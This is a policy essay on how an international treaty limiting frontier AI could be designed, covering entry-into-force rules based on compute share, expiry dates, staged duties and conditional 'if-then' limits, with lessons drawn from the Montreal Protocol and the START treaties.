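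Drafters could try to avoid the test ban's fate with a different rule for entry into force. They could require ratification by countries that together hold a set share of the world's compute. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, had a similar rule. It required at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the restricted chemicals in 1986. A simple count, like the chemical weapons treaty's requirement of 65 ratifications from any states, would work badly for AI, because 65 countries without large data centres could bring a treaty into force and change very little.

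Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's AI compute, China has 18% and everyone else has 12% (these figures are invented). If the treaty took effect once countries with 80% of compute had ratified it, it could do so without China, because the United States and the others have 82% between them. An 85% threshold would require both powers and nobody else. If China's share later fell to 14% and the others' rose to 16%, that threshold would no longer require China. Drafters could prevent this by using each country's share in a fixed base year, as the Montreal Protocol did. But they would then need an honest count of everyone's chips before the treaty gave anyone the power to check it.

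Any such rule also gives the United States a veto, so a third of the Senate could still block the treaty. Naming the two countries would be clearer but would have the same weakness. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the move to an agreement's next phase if unanimity looks unlikely. That would keep minor members from blocking progress, but a state outside the group might refuse to join if others could set the agreement's later terms.

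Another rule would reserve the fullest data for states that have accepted binding duties. Provisional members might learn only whether a site had passed its checks, while bound members could see the reasons for a failure and ask for a visit. This limit would be easier to enforce than one on seismic data, because a country outside the system has few other ways to get the information. But if only two states take part and neither is bound, the rule works only as a promise that both will see more once both have accepted limits.

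That promise may not be attractive, since each government would also have to show more. Until then, thinner data would make cheating harder to notice while governments were deciding whether to trust the system. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers a stronger reward by letting a country keep using its large chip clusters as long as inspectors can confirm that the use is safe. That gives outsiders a powerful reason to join, but only if the coalition already controls enough of the chip supply to make the threat of losing that use believable.

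An expiry date is the most direct protection against endless renewal. Finke recommends that a limit on AI training last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. He warns that developers who expected the limit to end would prepare to speed up afterwards, and that the deadline would attract lobbying. A pilot without limits would also give operators a reason to wait, though a smaller one, because they could postpone sensitive work until the monitors had gone.

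The larger harm from expiry is the loss of useful transparency. START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years and expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect 14 months later, and in the meantime neither country had a right to inspect the other's missile bases. New START itself expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

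A calculation with invented values shows when a deadline is worth that risk. Suppose monitoring alone is worth 10 units and a binding agreement is worth 100. Without a deadline, there is a 10% chance of an agreement, and otherwise the monitoring continues. The expected value is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

With a strict deadline, failure to agree leaves nothing, so the deadline is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of agreement from 10% to more than 19%. If an agreement were worth 1,000 units, because it would prevent a catastrophe, the chance would only have to rise to about 11%. People who think AI is extremely dangerous should therefore be more willing to risk losing the monitoring to get a limit. For anyone less worried, a strict deadline is probably a mistake unless there is good evidence that governments respond to deadlines.

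A softer version would end the pilot but continue the monitoring for four months, giving each side some time to respond. Finke recommends four months' notice before a state leaves an AI agreement, in part because the fastest construction of an advanced data centre has taken about that long. But the extension would also make the deadline less frightening, and so less likely to produce an agreement.

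Under staged duties, both governments would accept a little more at each step. In a hypothetical path described by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China begin with joint declarations and research on verification. They then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. The third stage adds limits and tests of the means to check them. The path has no dates, so the two governments could stop after the second stage and have only the reports and notifications.

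Drafters could attach a date to each stage and require both sides to act together. For example, after a year of notices, both would have to cap the size of their training runs or publicly explain their refusal. Ozone diplomacy is an encouraging example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to research without requiring cuts, and governments agreed on limits in Montreal two years later. But scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole between the two agreements, so the staged process was probably not the only cause. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for governments to begin with research and agree on limits later. He would impose the limit first and leave the conditions for relaxing it until later.

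Staging is risky because either government can stop once it has what it wants and keep everything it learned from the earlier stages. The country with the more advanced AI would usually have revealed more by then. Strict reciprocity adds another risk, since a single report delayed by a clerical error could lead the other side to suspend its own duties and halt the whole process.

Governments could agree to conditional limits without making an immediate sacrifice. They would commit now to a limit that applies only if AI crosses a stated danger threshold. IFP recommends this "if-then" approach as a way to plan for automated AI research, though it does not ask governments to commit to particular limits yet. Its examples of possible thresholds include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and misaligned behaviour causing more than a set amount of harm.

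People who disagree about the future can sign the same treaty if its limits apply only once a threshold is crossed. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if a limit applied. An official who sees a 2% chance of crossing the threshold expects the country to lose only 2 units by agreeing, while one who sees a 50% chance gets protection against something they consider quite likely. IFP similarly suggests that concrete thresholds might help people with different predictions compromise. Such a treaty could enter into force before its limits applied, so its inspectors would have legal powers from the start. That makes it the most promising of these rules where no moratorium exists.

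The main drawback of a limit that applies only above a threshold is that governments would argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold instead of about the limit itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe tests of dangerous abilities as an immature science. They cite an argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about viruses may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. A government that did not want the limit to apply could therefore dispute nearly any positive result. The proposed remedy is to design tests that would persuade sceptics, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners with AI help can complete the relevant laboratory work. Such trials are slow, and some would be too dangerous to run in full.

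Somebody also has to announce that AI has crossed the threshold. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to request special inspections of a country with a powerful protector, and they propose inspections triggered automatically by unusual computing activity. Conditional limits could use the same idea, but an automatic trigger would sometimes fire by mistake and stop valuable work. A rival could also cause an incident on purpose to set it off, a risk Finke raises about rules that depend on a record free of AI accidents. The treaty would need to be in force before anyone reached the threshold, so both governments would have to ratify it while many of their officials still thought the danger was hypothetical.
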